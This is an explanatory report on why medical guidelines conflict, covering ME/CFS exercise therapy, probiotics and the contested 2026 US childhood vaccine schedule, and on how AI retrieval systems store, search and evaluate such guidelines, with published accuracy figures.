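With a weight of 1, the drug is worth giving when the baseline risk is above 8%, and with a weight of 1.5, when it is above 12%. A and B therefore disagree only about patients whose risk is between 8% and 12%. Both panels would treat a patient whose risk is 14%, and neither would treat one whose risk is 6%, so an AI system that knew a patient's own risk could often give an answer that both would accept.

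Real panels rarely publish a weight, and many don't consciously use one. They also consider more than two outcomes, and a body that pays for care has to ask what else the money could buy. A drug can pass this test and still fail on cost, as tirzepatide did for the woman in Leeds.

A panel's interests are hard to detect partly because they can influence any number in the rule. A specialist who performs a procedure may honestly judge its harms to be small, and one who ran a trial may honestly believe the trial was good. Governments can also pressure panels, as in the dispute over the US childhood vaccine schedule.

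### Exercise and talking therapy for ME/CFS

Myalgic encephalomyelitis, also called chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), is a long-term illness with no known cure. Its core symptom is post-exertional malaise, in which even mild physical or mental activity makes the patient worse for days or weeks. Doctors, patients and researchers have disagreed for years about two treatments, graded exercise therapy (GET) and cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). In GET, the patient starts from a manageable level of activity and increases it step by step. CBT is a talking therapy that works on thoughts and habits.

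In 2007 NICE recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and graded exercise therapy (GET) for mild or moderate ME/CFS because they had "the clearest research evidence of benefit", as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE reverses advice on exercise therapy for treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* reports. NICE replaced that guideline in October 2021 and withdrew its support for GET (NICE, 2021). Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) published its own review in 2023.

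Secondhand accounts tend to make both positions sound more extreme. In *ARCagent*, which describes a question-answering system built on this dispute, Chen (2026) writes that NICE "prohibits" GET and CBT as primary treatments. NICE guidelines can't prohibit anything, and the recommendations in NICE's *Myalgic encephalomyelitis (or encephalopathy)/chronic fatigue syndrome* are milder. The committee tells clinicians not to offer exercise as a cure, or any programme with fixed increases in activity. Clinicians may consider a personalised exercise programme for patients who want one or feel ready to do more. A specialist physiotherapist oversees it, the patient starts below their usual level, and the activity can go down as well as up. CBT remains available to anyone who would like help managing their symptoms, as long as nobody presents it as a cure.

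IQWiG is just as cautious. Its *ME/CFS* (2023) reports a "hint", the weakest of the institute's levels of evidence, of a short- and medium-term benefit from CBT, for example on fatigue and return to work. IQWiG found no longer-term data and no suitable studies of severely ill patients, and one of its division heads said that CBT can't cure the illness but may help people cope a little better. For GET, the trials showed small average gains, such as walking a few metres further in six minutes. The draft report had also found a hint of benefit from GET, but IQWiG withdrew that finding after public comments because the trial data couldn't rule out serious harm.

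The two bodies nearly agree on CBT. NICE advises against GET, while IQWiG concluded that it could not reliably weigh GET's benefits and harms. A joint statement from patient groups, published by Fatigatio (2023), welcomed IQWiG's report for confirming GET's potential for harm, although IQWiG had said only that it couldn't rule out harm.

The two bodies' different tasks explain part of the remaining gap. According to IQWiG's *Current scientific knowledge on myalgic encephalomyelitis / chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS)*, the German health ministry commissioned the report in February 2021. IQWiG had to work out what the trials show, and could reasonably answer that the evidence was inconclusive. NICE's committee was writing a guideline for clinics that already offered GET, so it had to tell them whether to continue.

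They also used overlapping trials differently, starting with which patients counted. Many older trials didn't require participants to have post-exertional malaise, and patients without it may respond differently to exercise. NICE's *Evidence reviews for the non-pharmacological management of ME/CFS* (2021) kept those trials but treated their evidence as indirect unless at least 95% of participants had the symptom. IQWiG set its limit at 80% and discarded the trials that fell short. A translated extract from its final report, posted in a patient forum thread called *Germany*, says IQWiG started with 85 trials of all kinds of treatment and set aside 77 for lack of data on the symptom.

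Three trials informed IQWiG's assessment of the two therapies: PACE, a large British trial of both; GETSET, a British trial of guided exercise at home; and a Dutch trial of online CBT. PACE fell between the two limits, so it counted fully in Germany and as indirect evidence in England. In the draft, CBT also only narrowly met IQWiG's threshold for a relevant effect, which requires the lower end of the effect's interval to be above 0.2. According to the forum thread, the pooled effect was 0.39 and the lower end of its interval was 0.21.

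The difference between the 80% and 95% limits probably does not explain the whole dispute. NICE adopted the 95% rule late, after comments on its draft, and re-analysed the affected trials. GETSET then counted as direct evidence, but the overall quality ratings did not change. The evidence on GET was still of low or very low quality, partly because most comparisons relied on a single study, often a small one.

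The timing of the measurements mattered more. The benefits NICE found for GET were mostly at around 12 weeks. At 134 weeks there was no important difference in fatigue, and the committee suspected that early gains had faded. Another possible explanation is that PACE offered further treatment to patients who were still unwell after the first year, which would narrow the gap between the groups even if GET had worked. This is a disagreement about facts that the existing data can't resolve.

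The harms were even harder to establish. The trials showed no clinical difference in adverse events between GET and usual care, but NICE noted that few trials had reported harms. The committee therefore relied on studies of patients' experiences, in which people described getting worse, feeling pressed to continue and being blamed when it didn't help. Some of those studies recruited from a single source, such as an ME/CFS charity. After checking how many participants had post-exertional malaise, NICE lowered its confidence in the finding about worsening symptoms from moderate to low.

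NICE therefore had weak evidence of a small benefit and weak evidence of a harm, and it issued a firm "do not offer". This is close to what GRADE calls a discordant recommendation, and it doesn't neatly fit any of the accepted exceptions, because the harm was not well established. There is still a reasonable case for it, because harm from fixed increases in exertion is quite plausible in an illness defined by getting worse after exertion, and a patient may consider a long relapse much worse than a slightly shorter walk. In terms of the invented calculation, the committee gave an uncertain harm a heavy weight, while IQWiG declined to choose a weight. That part of the dispute is about values, and more trials would help only by making the harm rate less uncertain.

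The two bodies may also have had different treatments in mind. NICE defines GET by its fixed increases in activity, whereas IQWiG describes it as a gradual increase from an individual baseline. The trials varied too. In one small Australian trial in NICE's review, the researchers raised the workload only after three sessions in a row without worse symptoms, and reduced it if a patient felt worse afterwards. That sounds more like the programme NICE now allows than the one it rejects. IQWiG found it unclear whether patients had deteriorated after properly delivered GET or after other attempts to make them more active, and asked for trials to find out.

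Both reviews have critics. *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence* argues that NICE redefined the illness in a way that lowered the certainty of the trial evidence, and that it left out results from the trials' standard end points. Its lead author, Peter White, also led PACE. From the other side, *The Draft Report by the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Healthcare* argues that IQWiG had no evidence that either treatment is safe and effective. It contrasts patients' own ratings with exercise tests, citing a 2005 trial of GET in which physical functioning improved by 30% on the ratings but fell by 15% on the test. White has a stake in how people judge his trial, and NICE's committee included lay members with experience of the illness, but neither fact settles the dispute. The complaint about end points and the patients' reports both deserve an answer, whoever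 makes them.

### Two guidelines on probiotics

The two probiotics guidelines that graded the evidence on premature babies differently also disagree about much else. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) published one in 2020, and the European Society for Paediatric Gastroenterology, Hepatology and Nutrition (ESPGHAN) published the other in 2023. Preidis and colleagues compared them on eight conditions for which at least one had made a recommendation, and found no complete agreement on any. Preidis worked on the AGA's evidence review and his co-author Hania Szajewska led the European paper, so they know the reasoning first-hand but also have some reason to be kind to both sides.

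The sharpest contrast is over probiotics for children with acute gastroenteritis. The AGA conditionally recommends against them, with moderate certainty, while ESPGHAN conditionally recommends any of four products, with low or very low certainty. One reason is that the AGA gave more weight to North American trials, because most of its members practise there and the infections behind gastroenteritis vary by region. A product that shortens diarrhoea in one country may do little in another, so a European panel could accept the AGA's argument without changing its own advice.

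In their guidance on probiotics for premature babies, ESPGHAN looked only for products that prevent severe bowel inflammation, while the AGA considered six outcomes, including death, blood infection and length of hospital stay, and accepted products that might improve any of them. ESPGHAN also required at least two randomised trials of a product, while the AGA excluded trials in which patients or staff knew who was getting the probiotic. Both rules are sensible, but they exclude different trials. The AGA ended up with 13 strains or combinations to choose from, and ESPGHAN with two. One strain of *Limosilactobacillus reuteri*, DSM 17938, is on the AGA's list, but ESPGHAN considered the evidence for it insufficient.

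Guidelines also disagree because their developers differ on what counts as one treatment. An AGA review of irritable bowel syndrome found 76 trials of 44 different probiotic strains or combinations, and most of the positive results came from a single trial of a single product. The AGA recommends probiotics for this condition only within clinical trials. The British Society of Gastroenterology assessed probiotics as a group and suggested that they may work. NICE faced the same choice over ME/CFS, and set aside an existing systematic review by Cochrane partly because the reviewers had pooled every kind of exercise therapy. Pooling gives more patients and a more precise average, but the average may not describe any treatment a patient could take. Preidis and colleagues advise against pooling unless there is a clear reason to think the products work alike.

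They also argue that the disagreement over gastroenteritis matters less in practice than it seems, because a conditional recommendation for a treatment and one against it both ask the doctor to discuss the uncertainty with the family. This is mostly right, but a doctor who follows the AGA will still start that discussion expecting most families to go without the treatment. An AI system that reduces each guideline to "recommended" or "not recommended", however, will report a direct contradiction.

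A system can also report a conflict that isn't there. ESPGHAN strongly recommends either of two probiotic products to prevent diarrhoea in children taking antibiotics. The AGA has no recommendation on that question, but it has a conditional one on preventing *C. difficile* infection during antibiotic treatment, so a search for "probiotics with antibiotics" would return both documents. Anyone comparing them would need to notice that the AGA's panel had not advised against probiotics for ordinary antibiotic diarrhoea.

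## The split over the US childhood vaccine schedule

NICE and IQWiG disagree about exercise for ME/CFS, but anyone can look up what each currently recommends. This is much harder for US childhood vaccines, because the federal government has published contradictory schedules, a judge has suspended one of them, and the main paediatricians' society has issued its own. An AI system that always follows the newest official page could give parents advice that has no legal effect and that their paediatrician rejects.

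### How the schedule split

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, publishes the national schedule. For decades it relied on recommendations from a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), by the federal judge who heard the lawsuit over the schedule, describes in detail how that arrangement broke down.

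On 27 May 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 members of ACIP, and two days later began appointing new ones. In September the new committee voted to take COVID vaccines out of the "routine" category. In December it voted 8 to 3 to make hepatitis B vaccination an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus.

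Doctors give a routine vaccine by default unless the child has a medical reason to avoid it. Under the alternative, "shared clinical decision-making", there is no default, and the doctor and parents decide case by case.

On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, signed a memo that cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11. He acted on recommendations from the heads of three other federal health agencies and did not consult ACIP. The flu and rotavirus vaccines moved to shared decision-making. Others, such as the hepatitis B vaccine, became routine only for high-risk groups and a shared decision for everyone else.

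The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) had already published its own schedule in August 2025, and it issued a 2026 version later in January. Twelve other professional organisations endorsed the 2026 version, which differed little from the CDC's schedule of November 2024. By early June, at least 23 states and Washington, DC, had said they would follow the AAP, according to *Trump executive order directs CDC to ‘realign’ childhood vaccine recommendations*, a news report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre.

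The AAP and other medical societies had sued the government in July 2025. On 16 March 2026 Murphy stayed (temporarily suspended) the January memo, the appointments of 13 ACIP members and every vote the new committee had taken. He concluded that the societies would probably prove that the CDC could not change the schedule without ACIP, and that the new ACIP broke a law requiring balanced advisory committees.

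President Trump responded with two executive orders. On 29 May he told the CDC and ACIP to review a health department assessment of other countries' schedules and take "any appropriate steps" to match it. On 10 August he declared a schedule himself, in the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans*. It recommends vaccines against 11 diseases for all children: measles, mumps, rubella, diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough, polio, Hib, pneumococcal disease, HPV and chickenpox. The remaining vaccines are for high-risk groups or shared decision-making, as in the January memo.

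### The appeal and the 90-day plan

The government filed its appeal on 29 April, according to the court docket in Georgetown Law's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v Kennedy et al*. It challenged only the suspension of the 13 appointments, not the suspension of the January schedule or the committee's votes.

At the appeals court hearing on 6 October, the government's lawyer argued that ACIP could not meet because the court might block any new members too, and the chief appeals judge said Murphy had not explained what justified blocking the appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The docket listed no ruling as of 23 October.

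ACIP had not met since the March ruling and had cancelled two meetings. Murphy did not forbid new appointments and wrote that balancing the committee was the department's job, so the lack of a working committee is partly the department's choice. The Senate confirmed a new CDC director, Erica Schwartz, on 5 August. According to Medical Economics, this restored the sign-off that puts ACIP's recommendations into effect, but the new committee has cast no valid votes for her to approve.

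The August order gave a health department task force 90 days, until 8 November, to present plans to the president. The plans were to cover offering combined vaccines as single ones, reassessing the timing and sequence of the core vaccines, and developing alternatives to the aluminium compounds that strengthen some vaccines' effect. The order does not require anyone to publish the plans, so a search that finds nothing doesn't show whether the task force delivered them.

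### The arguments on each side

The administration mainly argues from a comparison with other wealthy countries. Its review found that the United States recommends more childhood vaccines than any of them, and more than twice as many doses as some European countries. It also found that most of the other wealthy countries keep vaccination rates high through trust and education instead of mandates. In court, the government's lawyers argued that the changes would build public trust and so increase uptake of "consensus" vaccines such as the measles vaccine.

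The comparison shows what other governments decided for populations with different disease rates and health systems, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if fewer American children had a particular vaccine. A country's total also depends on which vaccines are counted. CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026), a commentary critical of the administration, compared 11 countries and noted that Switzerland has a "supplemental" schedule with three vaccines recommended for everyone. Including them brings Switzerland's total to 17, the same as the CDC's before January.

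The administration also argues for parental choice, which the August order makes federal policy. This is a value, so no trial could refute it. But a routine recommendation doesn't force anyone to vaccinate a child. The requirements come from state laws on school attendance, which the January memo did not change.

The medical societies objected to both the changes and how they were made. According to Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr.'s Latest Childhood Vaccine Schedule Change Draws Lawsuit*, their complaint accuses the department of failing to consider whether the changes would lead to more serious illness and death, and of acting without appropriate data. In Murphy's account, the January memo relied on talks with health officials in Japan, Germany and Denmark, discussions with American officials, and a review of peer countries' practices and the evidence behind them. None of these is new evidence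 that the downgraded vaccines are unsafe, and the process bypassed the committee responsible for weighing such evidence.

The AAP's president, Andrew Racine, called the August order "not only disheartening but dangerous" and pointed to measles cases at a 35-year high, KFF Health News (2026) reports. The shorter list keeps the measles vaccine, so his point about measles applies better to the order's recommendation to split the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine into three shots.

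Murphy largely accepted the objection about process. He also found the evidence of a risk to public health more convincing than the evidence against it, and noted that the government had made little effort to dispute that risk. But he called the question of irreparable harm "a close call", and he ruled on procedure, not on whether the AAP's schedule is medically the best one.

### Which schedule governs what

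Legal force, payment, sound method and professional acceptance point to different documents here, so the answer depends on what the parent is asking.

| Question | Who or what decides | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must an insurer pay? | ACIP recommendations that the CDC director has adopted | Recommendations from before June 2025 |
| Which vaccines does the government buy for low-income children? | A separate ACIP vote | The January memo did not change the list |
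| Which vaccines does a child need for school? | State law | Varies by state |
| What does the state health department advise? | The state | At least 23 states and Washington, DC, follow the AAP |
| What will a doctor recommend? | The doctor, with the parents | Often the AAP's schedule |

Federal law requires most insurers to cover, free of charge, vaccines that have an ACIP recommendation "in effect". The government's *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) describes ACIP's recommendations as triggering coverage only once the CDC's director adopts them. The president's list is not an ACIP recommendation, and Groom Law Group's *White House Issues Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* concludes that the August order does not immediately change what health plans must cover.

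Vaccines for Children, the vaccine programme for low-income children, buys vaccines from a list that ACIP sets by its own vote. The committee's vice chair wrote in December 2025 that ACIP would still have to vote to bring the programme into line with the new schedule, but it never held that vote.

States set school vaccine requirements. The August order only advises them to reconsider theirs, but it also tells the attorney general to support legal action against state laws that conflict with federal duties on religious freedom and parental authority. The headline of JURIST's *Trump order directs Justice Department to sue states over vaccine exemptions* (2026) is stronger than the order's wording, which refers to furthering "meritorious legal actions". According to CIDRAP, by the end of July state legislatures had considered more than 400 vaccine bills in 2026 and passed nine, and no state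 had ended its childhood requirements. The federal schedule can still matter to schools, because some state laws refer to it.

Doctors may follow the AAP, but liability complicates their choice. In August 2025 Kennedy warned that the 1986 vaccine injury law would not protect recommendations that differ from the CDC's list. Murphy agreed that changes to the CDC's schedule affect liability, but did not decide how much moving a vaccine from routine to shared decision-making would affect it.

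### What simple rules would answer

Suppose the parent of a healthy eight-month-old asks an AI system in late August 2026 whether the baby should have a flu vaccine. The AAP recommends a yearly dose for every child aged six months or older who has no medical reason to avoid it. The federal recommendation in force also makes the vaccine routine, but the August order leaves the decision to the doctor and parents.

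A system that ranks government pages first could find the August order, the January memo and the CDC's earlier schedule. If it ranks the two recent documents highest, it will tell the parent that the vaccine is a matter for individual discussion. Both documents are official, but the judge has suspended the memo, and the order did not replace the CDC's schedule. The system may also find the state health department's page, which is a government page too and may point to the AAP, so ranking government pages first doesn't produce a single answer.

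The same rule could do more harm if a parent asks about measles. Under the August order, doctors should give the MMR vaccine as three separate shots "once such products are domestically available". No separate measles, mumps or rubella vaccines are licensed in the United States, and they are at least five to ten years away, according to CSPI, a consumer health organisation. A summary that drops the condition could lead a parent to wait for shots that don't exist. The CDC had counted 2,465 confirmed measles cases by 6 August 2026, more than in all of 2025 (Drug Discovery and Development, 2026).

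**A system that uses the newest document** would have changed its answer about flu several times in 2026.

| Newest document | Date | Answer on the flu vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| CDC's earlier schedule | Until 4 January | Routine |
| CDC's January memo | 5 January | Shared decision |
| AAP's 2026 schedule | Late January | Routine |
| First executive order | 29 May | Shared decision, through the review it endorses |
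| Second executive order and the AAP's flu advice | 10 August | Both |
| AAP's schedule page for parents | 17 August | Routine |

The 10 August documents share a date, so the system's answer would depend on how it breaks ties. The last row is the American Academy of Pediatrics' *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (2026), a general guide for families that restores the earlier answer only because of its date. The table omits the court order of 16 March because a library of medical recommendations would probably leave it out.

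**A system that follows the majority of medical societies** would answer that the vaccine is routine. This is the best of the three answers, and it matches the federal recommendation in force. But the 12 organisations that endorsed the AAP's schedule did not each produce a separate review, so counting them and the AAP as 13 independent judgements would overstate the support. The rule also does not cover payment or school entry.

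A system that reports only the societies' advice would also hide that federal policy differs on COVID vaccines. The AAP recommends them for all children aged 6 to 23 months, while Kennedy's directive of May 2025 is not among the actions that Murphy suspended.

A model that answers from memory could also get the flu question right by accident, an effect Tan and colleagues noticed in GPT-4o. Without any change to the model, the answer from one trained before 2025 would have matched federal policy until 5 January 2026, contradicted it for ten weeks, and matched it again after 16 March.

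A useful answer would tell the parent that the AAP and the federal recommendation in force both advise a yearly flu vaccine from six months of age. It would also explain that the president's August order would leave the choice to families and their doctors, and that the order has not changed insurers' duties.

### A published page without legal effect

A stay postpones the effect of a government decision while the court considers the case. It doesn't delete the decision or require anyone to rewrite every page about it. A reader of the January memo's original text therefore can't tell that a judge suspended it ten weeks later. The same is true of press releases about the committee's votes, such as the CDC's December 2025 announcement of the hepatitis B vote.

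In late May the CDC's website still listed an ACIP meeting for June, although the stay prevented the committee from acting, according to *The State of U.S. Vaccine Policy* (Brandstetter Figueroa, Mulholland and Steier, 2026). An AI system that checked only whether the page was live would have reported a meeting that could not go ahead.

News reports can also get the status wrong. AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, attributes the January changes to ACIP, the committee that the CDC bypassed. It also says the August order effectively reinstated the suspended policy. The order revives the list of 11 diseases, but the coverage laws still depend on ACIP.

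The status could change again. If the government wins its appeal, the January memo will remain suspended, because the appeal doesn't cover it. But the 13 members could return and vote for the same changes, and the CDC's director could adopt them. The 11-disease list would then have gone through the committee, as Murphy said the law requires, and an AI system that had learned to ignore the list would be out of date.

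## Storing and retrieving guidelines from mixed sources

The CDC's January memo doesn't show that it was suspended, so the developers of an AI system have to record that separately. The system can also lose much of the other information on an issuer's website that readers need to use a recommendation.

### From document to answer

Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) built a retrieval system on NICE's guidelines and documented every step in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, so their system is a convenient example to follow.

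They first downloaded 2,164 documents from NICE's data service on 16 July 2025 and kept the 300 clinical guidelines. This left out the technology appraisals, so the system can't retrieve the document that decides whether the NHS must fund tirzepatide. Downloaded copies also go out of date. NICE changed its tirzepatide recommendation that September, so even a complete copy from July would have held the old one.

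The guidelines averaged 9,611 words, so a program then split them into passages. It cut each one at its main headings, then divided any piece longer than 600 tokens (words or parts of words) at a subheading or paragraph break, repeating 50 tokens on both sides of the cut. It joined pieces shorter than 200 tokens to a neighbour. This produced 10,195 passages, about 34 per guideline.

Splitting a guideline in the wrong place can separate a recommendation from its limits. Tung (2025), in *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models*, quotes an example from the European Association of Urology, which advises considering a repeat test after a few weeks for a "moderately elevated PSA (up to 10 ng/mL)". PSA is a protein in the blood that doctors measure to look for prostate cancer. The quoted phrase gives only an upper limit, and the usual lower threshold of 3 ng/mL appears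 in another sentence. Without that sentence, the advice could seem to cover a man with an ordinary reading of 1 ng/mL.

Layout can also carry meaning. In NICE's thyroid guideline, a sentence about an extra hormone test follows a list of two groups: adults with a suspected pituitary problem, and children. The indentation shows that the sentence applies to both groups. An AI model that Lewis and colleagues used as a grader treated the sentence as applying only to children, and marked down a correct answer.

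Each passage then needs labels for its issuer, date, population and grade. Copying these from the front of the document would give some passages the wrong date and many the wrong grade, because the parts of a document often differ. NICE dates individual recommendations, and the one about biotin supplements in its thyroid guideline is marked 2023. GRADE ratings also apply to individual recommendations.

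Search comes next, and this system used two methods. A keyword method called BM25 favours passages that share words with the question, especially rare words. An embedding model turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then merged the two rankings by giving each passage the score

w₁ ÷ (k + rank₁) + w₂ ÷ (k + rank₂),

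where the ranks are the passage's places on the two lists, the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each list counts, and k is a constant that stops first place from counting for too much. With both weights at 1 and k at 60 (a common choice), a passage that comes second on both lists scores 0.0323. It narrowly beats one that comes first and fourth, which scores 0.0320. A slower model then reread the best 15 passages alongside the question and put them in a new order.

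This calculation does not take into account the issuer, date or grade, or whether the patient qualifies. To illustrate a good match, Lewis and colleagues use a question about dissolving a clot in the large veins of the pelvis and thigh, for patients who have had symptoms for the past month. The matching passage, which scores 0.95 for similarity, recommends considering the treatment for people whose symptoms have lasted less than 14 days. It is the right passage to find, but a model that overlooks the 14-day limit will recommend the treatment for a patient who does not qualify.

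In tests on 7,901 questions, the search ranked the right passage first for 81% and in the top ten for 99%. The keyword method alone ranked it first for 48%, and the best embedding model alone for 72%. The questions were fairly easy, though, because another AI model had written each one from the passage that was supposed to answer it, so each had exactly one right passage.

Real questions often need several recommendations, so the number of passages the system selects matters. Issaoui, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *The Selection Bottleneck Versus Attention Diffusion*, tested this on a Canadian guideline for children with concussion. They stored each recommendation as a separate, numbered passage and asked 52 questions. When the model received the three best-matching recommendations, its answers cited only 36% of the recommendations needed for a complete answer. This rose to 47% with five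 recommendations and 100% with the whole guideline in the prompt, although the typical answer then took about 45 seconds instead of 25.

The 100% may be too high, because the researchers based their list of necessary recommendations partly on an earlier chatbot's answers. They also did not tune the search. But the gap is large, and it suggests that a system should use search to choose a guideline and then give the model the whole guideline if it is short enough.

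When a library holds guidelines from several issuers, selecting only the best-matching passages can leave out an issuer entirely. If the system keeps ten passages and the ten best matches all come from NICE, the model will not receive a conflicting recommendation from WHO.

In the prompt, which is the last step, Lewis and colleagues told the model to answer only from the passages, reproduce any tables, and reply that it had found no relevant NICE guidelines if nothing fitted. They did not tell it to give dates or keep NICE's verbs. NICE shows the strength of a recommendation mainly through its verbs, using "offer" for firm advice and "consider" for weaker advice, so a model that replaces "consider" with "should" changes the recommendation's strength.

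Seven NHS clinicians then rated the answers to 70 questions. GPT-4.1 earned 98.7% of the marks for accuracy and o4-mini earned 96.6%. On average, each clinician judged one GPT-4.1 answer and three o4-mini answers unsafe, mainly because the answers lacked details, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening. An automatic check had given o4-mini 99.5% for faithfulness, which means the passages supported almost everything in its answers, but the check could not detect omissions. Both models date from 2025 and newer ones may omit less, but developers could not tell this from faithfulness scores.

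A system can avoid paraphrase by quoting the guideline directly. Lewis and colleagues describe a chatbot for a London hospital that displays only exact extracts. It found all the critical information in its test, but the test covered only six short documents.

### A record for each recommendation

Zhao and colleagues faced much the same problem in building a benchmark, because they wanted anyone to be able to check where each scoring criterion came from. They linked every criterion that contains a medical claim to a record of the source document's issuer, title, year and version, along with the exact source text, the target population, the region, any threshold, and the certainty of the evidence.

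Each source also has a tier, from A for evidence-based guidelines and safety documents to C for textbooks and hospital procedures. Because the tiers are not a validated grading system, the researchers don't let a program infer certainty or strength from them. A reader needs the tier, the certainty and the strength. For example, a consensus statement that strongly recommends a drug on very low certainty evidence would be tier B, with "very low" certainty and "strong" strength.

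The two recommendations on tirzepatide that apply differently to the woman in Leeds would look something like this. The last two rows are additions to the benchmark's record.

| Field | WHO | NICE |
|---|---|---|
| Document and version | Guideline, December 2025 | Technology appraisal, as changed in September 2025 |
| Region | All countries | England |
| Population | Adults with a BMI of 30 or more, except pregnant women | Adults with a BMI of 35 or more (usually 32.5 for some ethnic backgrounds) and a weight-related illness |
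| Certainty | Moderate | Not graded |
| Strength | Conditional | Not graded |
| Tier | A | Probably A |
| Legal effect | None | The health service must fund it |
| Status | In force | In force, with a phased start |

With these fields, a program can work out that a woman in England with a BMI of 33 is in the population WHO's guideline covers but, unless the lower threshold applies to her, not in NICE's. It could also add the two guidelines to a conflict registry. The tier field would not help, since both documents are probably in the top tier. The status field is for cases like the January memo, which would be marked "suspended".

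A full guideline record still has to be compared with the patient. Zhao and colleagues did not treat citing a guideline as evidence that it applied to a case. An AI program compared the guideline with the case on points such as age, other illnesses, thresholds, region and version, and classed each criterion as verified, lacking evidence, or an "applicability mismatch". The patient with a month-old clot would be a mismatch. Doctors reviewed every finding. The team used the latest valid version of each document unless it had a reason to use an earlier one, and sent unresolved conflicts to independent experts.

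Keeping versions should also let the team find every criterion that a revised guideline affects, but it has not yet tried this on an actual revision. The team needed records only for the claims in its test, and writing them for every recommendation in a collection of 40,000 documents would be an enormous job.

Issuers could do much of this work for everyone by publishing recommendations as structured data. NICE's data service already supplies guidelines in XML, which marks headings, lists and tables and so allowed Lewis and colleagues to split the text at its headings. This markup falls well short of identifying the population each recommendation applies to. NICE's plans for 2026/27 include a new system that stores content as separate components with a common data model. *Knowledge Platform* (2026), a July paper for NICE's board, requested up to £850,000 more to finish classifying those components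 and tracking their versions. That should eventually let developers see which individual recommendations have changed.

### One library with two urology guidelines

Most systems that researchers have tested hold guidelines from one issuer, so conflicts between issuers never arise. Tung describes a system that holds guidelines from both the European Association of Urology and the American Urological Association, which sometimes differ on whom to screen with a PSA test and how often.

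The system first extracts the patient's age and illnesses and estimates life expectancy, because neither guideline recommends screening men who are unlikely to live another ten years. For the remaining patients, it drafts one answer from each guideline, so that a closer match in one can't push the other out of the prompt, and then combines the answers. If the guidelines give different intervals between tests, the user sees both.

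The researchers wrote 44 fictional cases and ran each one through the system five times. The system agreed with a guideline in 95.5% of runs, and its answers did not vary between runs, so it in effect got 42 of the 44 cases right. Five junior doctors scored 62% from memory and 74% when they could look things up.

The system made two mistakes. In one, a fixed rule in the life expectancy step ruled out screening for a 72-year-old with strong risk factors for prostate cancer. In the other, the system advised an unnecessary repeat test for a 55-year-old with a normal PSA of 2.8, which it classified as "moderately elevated". The sentence giving the European threshold of 3 was in the same passage, so keeping the text together did not prevent this error.

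The researchers marked an answer correct if it agreed with either guideline. This is fair to the doctors, who mostly consulted only one. But a system that picked a guideline at random and followed it accurately would also get full marks, so the score doesn't show whether the advice suited the patient's country. Showing both intervals works well for a urologist, who can choose between them, but may not help a patient much without a reason to prefer one.

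### Curated libraries and the open web

A developer can collect approved documents or let the system search the web. Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025), in *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, compared the two approaches on 13 guidelines from the American Academy of Neurology. They wrote 130 questions, half of them about imaginary patients, and asked each one four times.

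| System | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 60% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 with web search | 67% | 11% |
| GPT-4o with a library of the 13 guidelines | 87% | 4% |

The remaining answers were inaccurate but not wrong. The comparison is biased towards the library because it held exactly the guidelines the questions were based on. The web search also used a different model. The library system did worse on cases (82%) than on factual questions (92%), probably because a patient description shares fewer words with a guideline than a factual question does.

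Retrieval also introduced errors. Systems repeated an outdated dose threshold from a retrieved document, merged contradictory guidelines on a heart defect, and found the right guideline but did not mention that the recommended treatment was off-label (outside the drug's licensed uses).

*Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, separated the effect of the sources from that of the model by putting the same questions to three versions of Perplexity, an AI search service. Each version searched the whole web in one round and only the academy's website and its journals' website in the other. The restriction raised correct answers from 60% to 78% for the weakest version, from 80% to 88% for the middle one, and from 81% to 89% for the strongest. For the weakest version, citing even one news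 site, blog or general health portal halved the odds of a better rating. The strongest showed no clear effect of this kind, so stronger models may be better at ignoring poor sources.

These gains measure agreement with the academy, since its guidelines supplied the right answers. Patients in Düsseldorf, where the researchers work, might reasonably expect advice based on German guidelines, which a system restricted to the American site could not give. Restricting the websites also doesn't control which version of a guideline the system retrieves. A list of approved sites that included the CDC's would not exclude the January memo.

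Some sources on the open web have something to sell. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots with questions such as whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's disease or help with autism or cerebral palsy. The researchers ran 540 queries from five cities and collected 5,025 links. About half of the links came from research institutions, 23.4% from businesses selling treatments, and 3.7% from governments and other public institutions.

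For-profit providers made up 53% of the links from Meta's Llama, 28% from Gemini, 24% from ChatGPT, 8% from DeepSeek, 4% from Claude and 0.8% from Grok. About 17% of the for-profit links led to clinics that sold a behavioural therapy for autism and didn't offer stem cells. The researchers believe these clinics had written pages about stem cells only to appear in searches.

Stem cells are close to a worst case because clinics market them heavily, and questions about them easily bring up clinics' sales pages. A question about blood pressure would probably bring up far fewer. The figures are also counts of links, not wrong answers. But the people most likely to ask about stem cells, such as parents of autistic children, are the ones these clinics are trying to reach, and a link beneath a confident answer gives a sales page some of the authority of a research paper.

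A curated library excludes clinic websites, but somebody has to update it, and it has nothing on topics its developers didn't foresee. Searching the open web avoids both problems but brings in clinic websites. A sensible compromise is to search the library first and let the system search the web only if it tells the user that it has done so. Some developers instead use a point-of-care reference such as BMJ Best Practice, whose editors do the curating.

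### Who may store which guideline
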